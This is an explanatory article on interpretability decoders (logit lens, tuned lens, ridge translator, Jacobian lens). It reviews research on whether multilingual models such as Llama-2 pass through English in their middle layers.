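# Tuned lenses and other learned decoders as tests of whether language models work internally in English

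## The finding to be checked: English words in the middle layers

Most large language models are trained mainly on English text but also work in many other languages. Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, is typical. Its training text was 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Even the Chinese share came to about 2.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), because the whole corpus contained two trillion. Researchers have asked whether such a model handles a Chinese prompt by internally translating it into English, working out the answer in English and then translating the answer back into Chinese.

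The evidence that language models work internally in English comes from decoding their middle layers. A language model is a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output goes to the step that picks a word. The logit lens applies that step directly to a middle layer's output, and on non-English prompts it often yields English words. Those words might reflect how the model computes, or they might partly be an artifact of the lens. One way to find out is to replace the lens with a decoder fitted to each layer separately, such as the tuned lens, and see whether the English words still appear.

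### How "fleur" becomes "花"

In one example from *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B a short list of French words, each followed by its Chinese translation. The list ended with the French word "fleur" and an opening quotation mark where the Chinese word should go. The model correctly ranked "花" (flower) first. But when they decoded the middle layers at that position, the top word was the English "flower", even though neither the prompt nor the answer contained any English.

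To see what "decoding a middle layer" means, it helps to follow the prompt through the model. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the prompt; in the 7B version, which has seven billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds it to what was there before:

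$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\big(h_1^{(j-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(j-1)}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is whatever layer $j$ has learned to compute. The hidden state keeps the same length throughout. After the last layer, $m$, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

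$$z = U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h^{(m)}\big), \qquad p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

In the flower example, the relevant hidden state is at the final quotation mark, because the model predicts the next token from that position.

The logit lens is the same calculation, run early. Because a hidden state from layer 20 has the same length as one from layer 32, nothing prevents anyone from treating it as though it were final:

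$$p^{(j)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(j)})\big)$$

The formula adds no parameters to train. It uses the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix, and it gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary at every layer.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post about OpenAI's GPT-2. The model's early guesses were often wrong but sensible. For a passage containing "GPT-3, an aut", the top continuation in some earlier layers was "oreceptor", and it became "oregressive" only later. The method wouldn't work on every model. A model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its hidden states arbitrarily at each layer. All the information would survive, but the unembedding matrix would turn it into gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why real models tend not to do this. Each layer adds to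 the existing vector, so directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next, and the usual training recipe penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

Belrose and colleagues, who proposed the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two model families, BLOOM and GPT Neo. They also warned that a feature may be represented differently in the middle of a network than at the end, so even readable output can mislead. nostalgebraist cautioned that the logit lens extracts only some of the information in a hidden state.

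### What Wendler and colleagues measured

One example, "flower", proves little, and the logit lens produces tokens without identifying their language. The token "an", for instance, is a word in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore needed prompts with one obvious next word, in a form that belongs to only one language. They designed three tasks. In translation, the model sees four word pairs and has to complete a fifth, as with "fleur". In repetition, it sees four Chinese words, each written twice, and then a fifth that it has to repeat. In the slightly harder cloze task, it sees two solved examples and then a description with a blank, such as one of an object used to play soccer and basketball, and has to supply the missing word ("ball"). GPT-4 wrote the descriptions in English, and the researchers translated them with DeepL.

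The test used 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and whose English translations are also single tokens. Repeat experiments used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, excluding any that begin with the same token as their English counterpart. The French "photographier", for instance, was excluded because it starts with "photo".

With such words the measurement is simple. The probability of Chinese at layer $j$ is the probability that the logit lens gives to "花" at that layer, and the probability of English is the probability it gives to "flower":

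$$P(\text{lang}=\text{ZH}) = p^{(j)}(\text{花}), \qquad P(\text{lang}=\text{EN}) = p^{(j)}(\text{flower})$$

Where a word can start with several different tokens, the researchers add up the tokens' probabilities, so that "fl" and "flow" also count towards "flower". The two words' probabilities need not sum to one, and in many layers both are close to zero. The test is clean because it is narrow, measuring only these two words. A layer that decoded to "blossom" would not count towards English. The researchers used the logit lens rather than the tuned lens because they expected the tuned lens's training to remove the signal they were looking for.

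The experiments covered the three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers. All three showed the same pattern on translation into Chinese (353 prompts, with German, French and Russian as the source languages) and on the Chinese cloze task (139 prompts). During the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one gets any noticeable probability. Around the middle layer, the probability of the English word rises sharply and then declines, while that of the Chinese word grows slowly. The Chinese word overtakes the English one late and rises steeply over the last five layers. The source-language word, "fleur" in the example, stays at zero throughout, so the lens does not decode the middle layers as a leftover of the prompt.

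Wendler and colleagues also plotted the path of the hidden states on a two-dimensional map. When the model translates a German word into Chinese, the path passes through a cluster of English tokens before it reaches a cluster of Chinese ones. But the distances on the map come from the same logit-lens probabilities, so the map shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

The results for repetition were less consistent. For Chinese, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one or even faster. For German, French and Russian, English still came first, even though copying a word requires no translation. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may first have to understand that the prompt calls for copying. They also suspect that vocabulary plays a role. All their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones, and a language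 whose words have their own tokens seems to rely less on English. If so, English dominance would partly reflect which words have their own token. Their Estonian results fit this explanation badly, though. Only one of 99 Estonian words is a single token, yet on the copying task Estonian overtook English already in the middle layers, much as Chinese did. On translation, Estonian followed the usual pattern, with English in the middle layers and Estonian at the end, and so did Chinese in Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer.

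### Token energy and the "concept space"

Wendler and colleagues stop short of concluding that Llama-2 translates into English, thinks, and translates back, and their reason is geometrical.

Each row of the unembedding matrix is a vector for one token, in the same space as the hidden states. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state, so a token scores high when the two point in similar directions. If part of a hidden state were at right angles to every token vector, it would change no logit and the logit lens would not show it, though later layers could still use it. No direction in Llama-2 is completely hidden in this way, because the token vectors together span the whole space. But they span it very unevenly. A quarter of the principal components (the directions along which the token vectors vary most) account for half of the variance, so a direction's effect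 on the output can range from large to almost none.

Token energy measures how much of a hidden state lies in the directions that matter. Write $u_t$ for the vector of token $t$ and $v$ for the size of the vocabulary. Then

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_s\sum_t \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token vectors. The denominator is the same average among the token vectors. A value of 100% would mean that the hidden state is as close to the token vectors as a typical token vector is.

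When the 70B model translates into Chinese, its 80 layers fall into three phases, based on token energy and the logit lens together. In the table, entropy measures how spread out the decoded distribution is. It would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Language that dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
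| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

In the middle row, the lens assigns high probability to English, but token energy does not change until Chinese becomes more probable than English. If the model had simply produced the word "flower" and then started again from there, we would expect the hidden state to look like one that is about to output a word. By this measure it doesn't. Most of it points in directions that have little effect on the next token in any language.

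English can have most of the probability even though so little of the hidden state concerns output, because of the lengths of the vectors. After normalisation, a hidden state of the 70B model has a length of about 90, and a token vector has an average length of 1.52. A logit is therefore about 137 times the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 0.05 higher for "flower" than for "花", the logits differ by almost 7, and the softmax makes "flower" roughly 900 times as probable. Because curves of this kind show probabilities, a slight lean towards English in the hidden state can look overwhelming.

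Wendler and colleagues build a conceptual model from this, with three phases. In the first, the network assembles a usable representation of the input, for instance by joining the pieces of a word that the tokeniser has split. In the second, it works in a "concept space", where the hidden state represents the idea of a flower along with other information, such as the context and the language of the answer. The vectors of all words for flower lie fairly near this concept, but the English one lies nearest because so much of the training data was English. In the third, the network turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards information that isn't needed to predict the next token, which is why token energy jumps. On this account, the network's internal common language consists of concepts biased towards English, which makes English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely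 lexical, sense".

The argument is good evidence against the crude picture of a model that writes out an English word and translates it, but weaker evidence that the model works in concepts. Low token energy means that most of the hidden state has little to do with immediate output. It doesn't measure what the rest contains, and Wendler and colleagues admit that they have a limited understanding of how the concept space is structured. A state that worked entirely in English but wasn't yet ready for output could also have low token energy. The final value is still only 30%, so the case rests on a rise by half from a low base. Wendler and colleagues also point out that the tasks are toy-like single-word exercises.

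### What happens when the training text is less English

If English dominance comes from English-heavy training, it should be weaker in models trained on a smaller share of English text. Several groups have tested this, mostly with the same lens and the same kinds of prompt.

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models with 13 billion parameters. Llama-2's training text was 0.10% Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese. Since most Japanese words take several tokens, they calculated a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, feeding in the correct earlier ones each time. They tested 166 words that exist in Japanese, Chinese, French and English, choosing ones that Japanese and Chinese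 write with different characters.

With Japanese as the target language, Llama-2 went through English as before. Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to both Japanese and English. In LLM-jp English was nearly absent on the repetition and cloze tasks, and Japanese dominated. The researchers then asked for answers in languages that neither Japanese model had seen much of. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese on the way to a Chinese answer and English on the way to a French one. Swallow showed both languages in every task, with English ahead. (In its translations between French and Chinese, Japanese was stronger when the target was French, the reverse of what one would expect, and the researchers could only guess at the reason.)

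The follow-up by Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, added models specialised in Chinese, French and Arabic. In the cloze task, models trained on a balanced mix of languages from the start relied mostly on the language they specialised in. Those that began as English models and received extra training later showed both languages, with English usually more probable. The one exception among the balanced models was the French-English Lucie-7B, which sometimes gave more probability to the English word. The researchers attributed this to words that the two languages share. Their best example is a translation of the French "préparation" into Chinese, where the right answer is "准备". Llama-2's middle layers decode to the beginning of the English "prepare", while LLM-jp's decode to the Japanese "準備". So when a model translates through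 a third language, it seems to use whichever well-learned language is most readily available, which need not be English.

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) tracked 13 languages at once in the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23, Cohere's model for 23 languages. When the model translated from English to Chinese, several languages became active in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. In Llama 3.1-8B, which was trained mostly on English, few languages besides English appeared. Aya-23's balanced training data made other languages active alongside English, but English remained significantly stronger than the others. In a third model, Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, Chinese dominated most of the layers on the same translation task, even though the model is Llama-2 with later training in Chinese, just as Swallow is Llama-2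 with later training in Japanese. How much English remains after further training evidently varies between models.

English-to-Chinese prompts are an awkward test of whether a model passes through English, because English is already there as the source language. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) therefore used translation prompts in which neither language was English. Llama-2-7B gave the English word a relatively high probability across its layers. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, where the target language also rose earlier. These models differ in more than their training languages. *OpenSeal* (2026), a project to build an open model for Southeast Asian languages, provides a closer comparison. It reports results on the Chinese cloze task at successive points in the training of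 two 7B models, one trained only on parallel data and the other on multilingual data. Both had a pronounced English phase around layer 24 throughout training, but the multilingual one generally gave English less probability, most clearly in layers 30 and 31.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, applied the logit lens to Qwen1.5, a family of Alibaba models trained on a large share of both English and Chinese. They found no English in the middle layers, whereas Mistral-7B went through English in their Chinese, Japanese and Russian tests. This would be the clearest exception on record, but the evidence is thin. The paper reports the result in one sentence, with no plot and no mention of which Qwen1.5 sizes it applies to. It is also unclear whether the middle layers decoded to Chinese, to the target language or to nothing readable, each of which would have different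 implications.

The results suggest that the English phase is not a general property of these networks. It loosely tracks the languages in the training text. The results don't settle whether the English is in the model's computation or comes from decoding with the logit lens, because the training text shapes both. A model trained on 90% English text ends up with hidden states and an unembedding matrix that both reflect English, and the logit lens multiplies the two.

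### Three claims behind one observation

The claim that a model "works in English" may mean any of three things, and the evidence so far supports some of them much more strongly than others.

The most modest claim is that English tokens can be decoded from the middle layers. This is true for Llama-2 with the logit lens, and several groups have reproduced it. But the result depends on the decoder as well as the hidden state, so a different decoder may give a different answer even when the model is unchanged. The tuned lens and other learned decoders test the claim directly.

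A stronger claim is that the hidden state itself lies nearer to English than to other languages, which requires a way to measure nearness. Wendler and colleagues measure it against the output vectors of English words. The logit lens takes dot products with those same vectors, so by this measure being near English is almost the same as decoding to English words. Another method is to collect the hidden states that a model produces while it reads text in each language, and see which collection a new state resembles. Bayazit and colleagues point out that the two measures can disagree, since a state may resemble the French collection without decoding to French words, or decode to English words while its position doesn't look particularly English. They regard such disagreement as a sign that the methods pick up different aspects of what the model does. There is no independent record of the "true"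 latent language against which to check either method.

The strongest claim is that the later layers use the English form of the answer to arrive at the Chinese one. This is the popular version. Wendler and colleagues quote, for example, a remark in an Estonian news report that the machine thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment. Researchers still make more careful versions of the claim. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* that predictions inside reasoning models develop in much the same way across languages and broadly in line with English, and they took this to suggest "an English-centered latent reasoning pathway".

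Some observations hint that the lean towards English affects content as well as word choice. Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-2, in Japanese, in which month the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers favoured September, when American schools start, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in the later layers. However, this is one question from a small set, and the model did reach the right answer.

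Decoding alone can't establish that the model's output depends on the intermediate English step. The word "flower" may be a by-product, the nearest label for a hidden state that the later layers use in some other way. If so, the model would still write "花" after the state's lean toward English was removed. Testing this requires changing the hidden state and observing the output.

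## How the tuned lens and other learned decoders work

A second decoder can check the logit lens only if there is some reason to trust it more. Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix specific faults in the logit lens by correcting the middle-layer state before decoding it. Two later decoders, the ridge translator and the Jacobian lens, also correct this state but estimate the correction differently.

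### What is wrong with the logit lens

The logit lens fails on BLOOM and GPT-Neo in different ways. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the lens's top token is often the input token, the one the model has just read. On a French prompt, the same fault would produce French words in the middle layers, and someone might conclude that the model works in French. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues decoded an excerpt from the abstract of a machine learning paper and found nothing interpretable before layer 21, even with an extended logit lens. This version, which nostalgebraist devised for the GPT-Neo models in 2021, runs the model's last layer on the middle-layer state before decoding it.

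Belrose and colleagues use the term "representational drift" for the change in how successive layers represent features. They measured it in Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. For each layer they computed a covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the hidden state vary together across many tokens. The matrices of layers that are farther apart are less alike, and the matrix often changes sharply at the final layer. A few entries of the hidden state also vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two such outliers appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from then on. The model applies its unembedding matrix only to final-layer states, so middle-layer states with a different covariance are unlike the input that matrix normally receives.

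The drift is mostly gradual. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues removed one layer at a time and passed the state on unchanged. Removing the first layer ruined the model's predictions, but removing any other layer made almost no difference. If neighbouring layers used unrelated coordinates, removing one should do much more damage. This suggests that a fairly simple correction might convert a middle-layer state into the final layer's coordinates.

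The logit lens is also biased, in a precise statistical sense. Take a large sample of text. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, average the probability that the model's final layer gives to $v$ over all positions in the sample, and call the result $\bar p(v)$. Then average the probability that the lens gives to $v$ at layer $j$ over the same positions, and call that $\bar q_j(v)$. The lens is unbiased at layer $j$ if the two averages agree for every token. In practice they never agree exactly, so Belrose and colleagues measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

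$$\text{bias}_j = D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_j) = \sum_v \bar p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_j(v)}$$

For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens has a bias of about 4 to 5 bits. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens underestimates token probabilities by a factor of 16 to 32 on geometric average, with tokens weighted by the probability the model gives them. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, or about half a percent, although the second model is 75 times the size of the first.

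Belrose and colleagues worry about bias because readers may treat the lens's layer-by-layer output as a record of beliefs that change with evidence. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that anyone can predict beforehand. The logit lens's predictions do, so someone who knew the direction could bet on the tokens given too little probability and expect to profit.

This definition of bias takes the final layer as the standard, so a lens that gives English tokens more average probability in the middle layers than the model gives them at the end counts as biased, whatever the reason. The definition also compares only averages, so a lens can have low bias and still be uninformative. For example, a lens that returned the distribution $\bar p$ at every position, regardless of the text, would have no bias.

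### Building the tuned lens

Every layer adds its update to the hidden state, so the final state is the middle-layer state plus all the updates still to come:

$$h^{(m)} = h^{(j)} + \sum_{k=j+1}^{m} f_k$$

Here $f_k$ is short for the update that layer $k$ computes. The logit lens decodes $h^{(j)}$ alone, which amounts to setting the whole sum to zero. That choice is arbitrary, and nothing in training forces the updates to average to zero. If the later layers nearly always add a large amount to one particular entry, every middle-layer state will lack that amount, and the logit lens will misread them all in the same way.

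The obvious repair is to replace the missing sum with a constant. Belrose and colleagues add a vector $b_j$ for each layer and learn its value from text. This vector can supply the later layers' average contribution.

A constant can't correct for drift, because drift changes the meaning of the directions themselves. Belrose and colleagues therefore also multiply the state by a learned matrix $A_j$, which they call a change of basis. Each entry of the new state is a weighted sum of all the entries of the old one, so the matrix can shrink an outlier, rotate the state or swap directions around. With both corrections in place, the tuned lens is

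$$p^{(j)}_{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_j h^{(j)} + b_j)\big)$$

The pair $(A_j, b_j)$ is the translator for layer $j$, which maps a state from that layer's coordinates into the final layer's. The name has nothing to do with human languages. The map is affine, meaning that it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant.

The tuned lens still uses the model's own unembedding matrix $U$. One could instead train a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but it would be much larger than a translator's matrix. In Llama-2-7B, a translator's matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 17 million, while an unembedding matrix has 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million. Belrose and colleagues also found that new unembedding matrices needed considerably more training and often ended up with worse predictions.

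The translator needs something to aim at, and this is the choice on which much of the later argument turns. Belrose and colleagues train each translator so that the decoded distribution comes as close as possible to the one the model finally produces:

$$\min_{A_j,\,b_j}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p^{(m)} \,\|\, p^{(j)}_{\text{tuned}}\big)\Big]$$

The expectation is an average over positions in the training text. For example, if the model's final output gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and the lens at layer 10 gives it 0.1, that token adds 0.8 × log₂ 8 = 2.4 bits to the divergence at that position. Gradient descent adjusts the translator to bring the lens's distribution closer to the model's.

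The translator learns to match the model's own prediction, including its mistakes, rather than the word that actually comes next in the text. This is deliberate, because a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) that learns from the correct answers may compute answers that the model itself hasn't computed. Its readings would then reflect the probe's abilities more than the model's.

### What the tuned lens learns from

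Training starts with $A_j = I$ and $b_j = 0$, which makes the tuned lens identical to the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues then run 250 steps of gradient descent, each on $2^{18}$ (about 262,000) tokens, for a total of about 65.5 million tokens, while keeping the language model frozen. They can train translators for all of a model's layers in under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics cards.

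They wanted text close to what each model had seen in pretraining. Where they could, they fitted the translators on one part of the validation set (text set aside from training) from the model's own pretraining data and evaluated them on another part. OPT's validation set is not public, so a member of the OPT team helped them do this for that model.

BLOOM and GPT-2 have no public validation set either, so Belrose and colleagues used the validation set of the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. This is reasonable for GPT-2, but BLOOM was built to be multilingual, and its tuned lens, the only one in the paper for such a model, learned its translators mainly from English. The constant $b_j$ supplies what BLOOM's later layers add on average over the Pile, and the matrix is fitted to the same text. Neither may be right for Chinese or Arabic text, where the later layers may add something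 quite different. The perplexity results for BLOOM can't reveal such a problem, because they come from the Pile too.

### How well it works

Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the tokens that actually follow. A perplexity of 20 is as bad as a uniform guess among 20 tokens. On Pythia models of various sizes and on GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, and its results varied less between models. Belrose and colleagues also ran both lenses on BLOOM 560M, with and without the model's last layer, and the tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity either way. It also greatly reduced the bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

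These gains hold on text that Belrose and colleagues hadn't used for training. But a lens trained to match the model's final predictions ought to predict the next word better than an untrained one. The perplexity results show that an affine map can approximate the final prediction from a middle-layer state, but not that the model has already made that prediction at that layer.

Two experiments on transfer help show what the translators learn. In the first, Belrose and colleagues applied the translator for one layer of Pythia 12B to another layer. The predictions got only slightly worse for nearby layers, and got worse mostly where the two layers' covariance matrices differed (the rank correlation between loss and matrix similarity was −0.78). Translators trained on layers with the two outlier entries also did worse on layers without them than the other way round. These results fit the idea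 that the translators correct for drift.

The other transfer was from LLaMA 13B, Meta's predecessor to Llama-2, to Vicuna 13B, a chat model that its developers made by fine-tuning LLaMA. Belrose and colleagues copied LLaMA's translators to Vicuna without further training, kept Vicuna's own unembedding matrix, and compared the result with a lens trained directly on Vicuna. They trained both lenses on RedPajama, an open replication of LLaMA's training data. On RedPajama text, the copied lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from the model's final output than the lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of conversations from Anthropic, there was no significant difference. So this kind of fine-tuning leaves the hidden states in much the same coordinates. The same may not be true of Swallow, because further training in Japanese changes a model much more than training it to chat.

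### Causal basis extraction

A decoder can make accurate predictions from features that the model doesn't use. For example, a trained lens may rely on a direction in the hidden state that correlates with the output but has no effect on it. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed a method called causal basis extraction to test whether the directions that influence the tuned lens's predictions also influence the model's output.

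The method erases one direction at a time. To erase a direction $v$ from a hidden state $h$, they replace the component of $h$ along $v$ with its average over a dataset, and leave the rest of the state alone. (Replacing it with zero could produce a state unlike anything the model normally encounters, and the output might then change for that reason alone.) Write $r(h, v)$ for the state after erasure and $g$ for the function under study, which here is the tuned lens. The influence of the direction is the average change in the output:

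$$\sigma(v; g) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(g(h)\,\|\,g(r(h,v))\big)\big]$$

An optimiser searches for the direction that influences the lens most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erase each direction from the model's hidden states, run the remaining layers, and record how much the final output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the influence of directions on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. Belrose and colleagues found no directions that had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. Such directions would have been evidence that the lens relied on coincidences. The model was slightly more sensitive than the lens, in that every direction they erased had at least some effect on the model's output.

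A follow-up experiment measured the direction of the change as well as its size. If an intervention makes the lens raise the probability of "dog", the model's output should raise it too. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the values along the ten most influential directions at each layer with values from another, randomly chosen text, then compared the change in the lens's reading with the change in the model's output. The two changes agreed better in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

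This is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on things the model uses. However, the experiments measure use by the effect on the model's final prediction, which the lens is also trained to match. They don't show that a word the lens reads out at layer 18 is a step in the model's computation at that layer.

They also provide no evidence about languages other than English. The search for influential directions used a sample of about 131,000 tokens from the Pile. Besides the perplexity tests, BLOOM appears in an experiment on classification tasks with misleading examples in the prompt, for which the paper shows results on SICK, an English dataset of sentence pairs. Belrose and colleagues tested transfer between layers and between models but not between languages, and don't break down any result by language. Any non-English text in the Pile and RedPajama is included in the averages.

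### The ridge translator

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the various lenses as applying a map to the hidden state and then multiplying the result by the model's own unembedding matrix. The lenses differ only in the map, so one can build a new lens by estimating the map in a new way. At the final layer, all the lenses are the same.

One of the decoders that He and colleagues use is a ridge translator, which they describe as related to the tuned lens. Ridge regression is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Applied to hidden states, it takes the form

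$$\min_{A_j,\,b_j}\; \sum_i \big\|y_i - A_j h_i^{(j)} - b_j\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\|A_j\|^2$$

where $h_i^{(j)}$ is the middle-layer state at position $i$, $y_i$ is the vector that the map should produce from it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual choice for $y_i$ is the final-layer state at the same position. The problem has an exact solution, so there are no training steps:

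$$A_j = C_{yh}\,(C_{hh} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $C_{hh}$ is the covariance matrix of the middle-layer states and $C_{yh}$ is the covariance between the targets and those states, both computed as sums over positions.

He and colleagues fitted each ridge translator on only 100 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. If each text has 128 tokens, that yields 12,800 hidden states. For a model such as Qwen3.5-9B, whose states have 4,096 entries, every row of $A_j$ needs 4,096 coefficients. With so little data, plain regression could easily fit the peculiarities of those texts. The penalty discourages this by pulling the coefficients towards zero unless the data strongly support other values.

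The tuned lens and a ridge translator that aims at final-layer states both look for the linear map that best predicts the model's final result from a middle-layer state, but they measure error differently. The ridge translator uses squared error, which treats all directions of the hidden state alike, including those with almost no effect on any token, while the tuned lens uses KL divergence, which counts only errors that change token probabilities. The difference could be considerable, because Wendler and colleagues' measurements of token energy suggest that most of a middle-layer state may lie in directions that matter little for the next token.

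### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's interpretability team. It is based on how a slight change to the model's middle-layer state would affect its later states, and it involves no prediction.

For a single text, calculus gives the answer. The Jacobian is the matrix of all the derivatives of the final-layer state with respect to the middle-layer state. The number in row $a$ and column $b$ is the rate at which entry $a$ of the final state changes when entry $b$ of the middle-layer state changes. This matrix depends on the text, because the later layers do different things in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues want the general tendency of a direction to make the model say something, not its particular use in one sentence. So they average:

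$$J_j = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(m)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(j)}_{t}}\right]$$

The average runs over texts, over the position $t$ of the nudge, and over all positions $t'$ from there to the end of the text. Including later positions is a real departure from the tuned lens, which concerns only the next token. A direction counts in the Jacobian lens if it makes a word more likely at any later point. Once the matrix is in place, decoding works as before:

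$$p^{(j)}_{\text{Jacobian}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_j h^{(j)})\big)$$

If $J_j$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens again. There is no constant term.

To compute the matrix, Gurnee et al. run the model on a text, then use backpropagation, the standard algorithm for derivatives in neural networks, to calculate how each entry of the final state depends on every earlier layer. This takes one backward pass per entry, so thousands per text. They repeat it for 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from a mix of text resembling pretraining data. The total of 128,000 tokens is about one five-hundredth of the number used to train a tuned lens, but each token takes far more computation. He et al. took about 11 hours on an A40 GPU to compute a Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-9B from 100 texts, and estimate that 1,000 texts would take about 110 hours.

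The Jacobian lens is not very sensitive to how it is computed. By Gurnee and colleagues' own measures, a lens computed from as few as 10 texts beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more texts improved it modestly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their default model, they take derivatives of the second-to-last layer's states because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. Using medians instead of means, or keeping the model's attention to earlier tokens fixed, made little difference to what the lens could find.

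### Regression and derivatives compared

Gurnee and colleagues call the objective of the tuned lens correlational and that of their own lens causal. A small example shows the distinction. Suppose that one coordinate $c$ of the hidden state records that the text is a recipe, and that no later layer makes any use of $c$. The later layers do look back at the earlier words, find cooking terms there, and raise the score of "oven". Write $y$ for that score, $x$ for the part of it that really depends on the hidden state at this position, and $e$ for the part that comes from the earlier words:

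$$y = x + e, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial c} = 0, \qquad \text{regression slope on } c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

(The last formula assumes that $c$ is unrelated to $x$.) In recipes, $c$ and $e$ are both high, so their covariance is positive and the regression uses $c$ to predict "oven". This is right if the aim is prediction, but the derivative is zero because changing $c$ would have no effect.

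The two approaches do coincide under special conditions. A result in statistics known as Stein's lemma concerns a vector $x$ that follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and any smooth function $g$ of it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x-\mu)\big]$$

The left side is the average derivative, and the right side gives the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression of $g(x)$ on $x$. If hidden states were Gaussian and the output depended only on the hidden state at one position, a regression without a penalty would recover the average derivative. Gurnee and colleagues use the lemma to motivate extending their lens to multi-token words, and point out that neither condition really holds. The recipe example violates the second condition because $e$ comes from elsewhere in the text.

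The Jacobian lens is causal only in a limited sense. It describes the effect of tiny changes averaged over many texts, and the effect in a particular text may be different. For example, a direction that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half would have an average effect of zero. Like a regression, the average also depends on which texts are used.

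### How the three lenses compare in practice

Gurnee and colleagues tested the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on prompts that require the model to work out a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one, it must identify Mars before it can answer "red". They number the layers from 0 to 100 regardless of the model's actual depth. The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens's top token is "red" from layer 38 onwards, though "Mars" appears lower in its ranking in some layers.

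They did the same for six kinds of prompt, including multilingual ones, and counted how often each lens ranked the hidden word among its top tokens in any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. The tuned lens did worst, and on two kinds it almost never ranked the hidden word that high. In both, the next token at the position they decoded was a full stop or a line break, so a lens designed to predict the next token would tend to show that instead of the hidden word.

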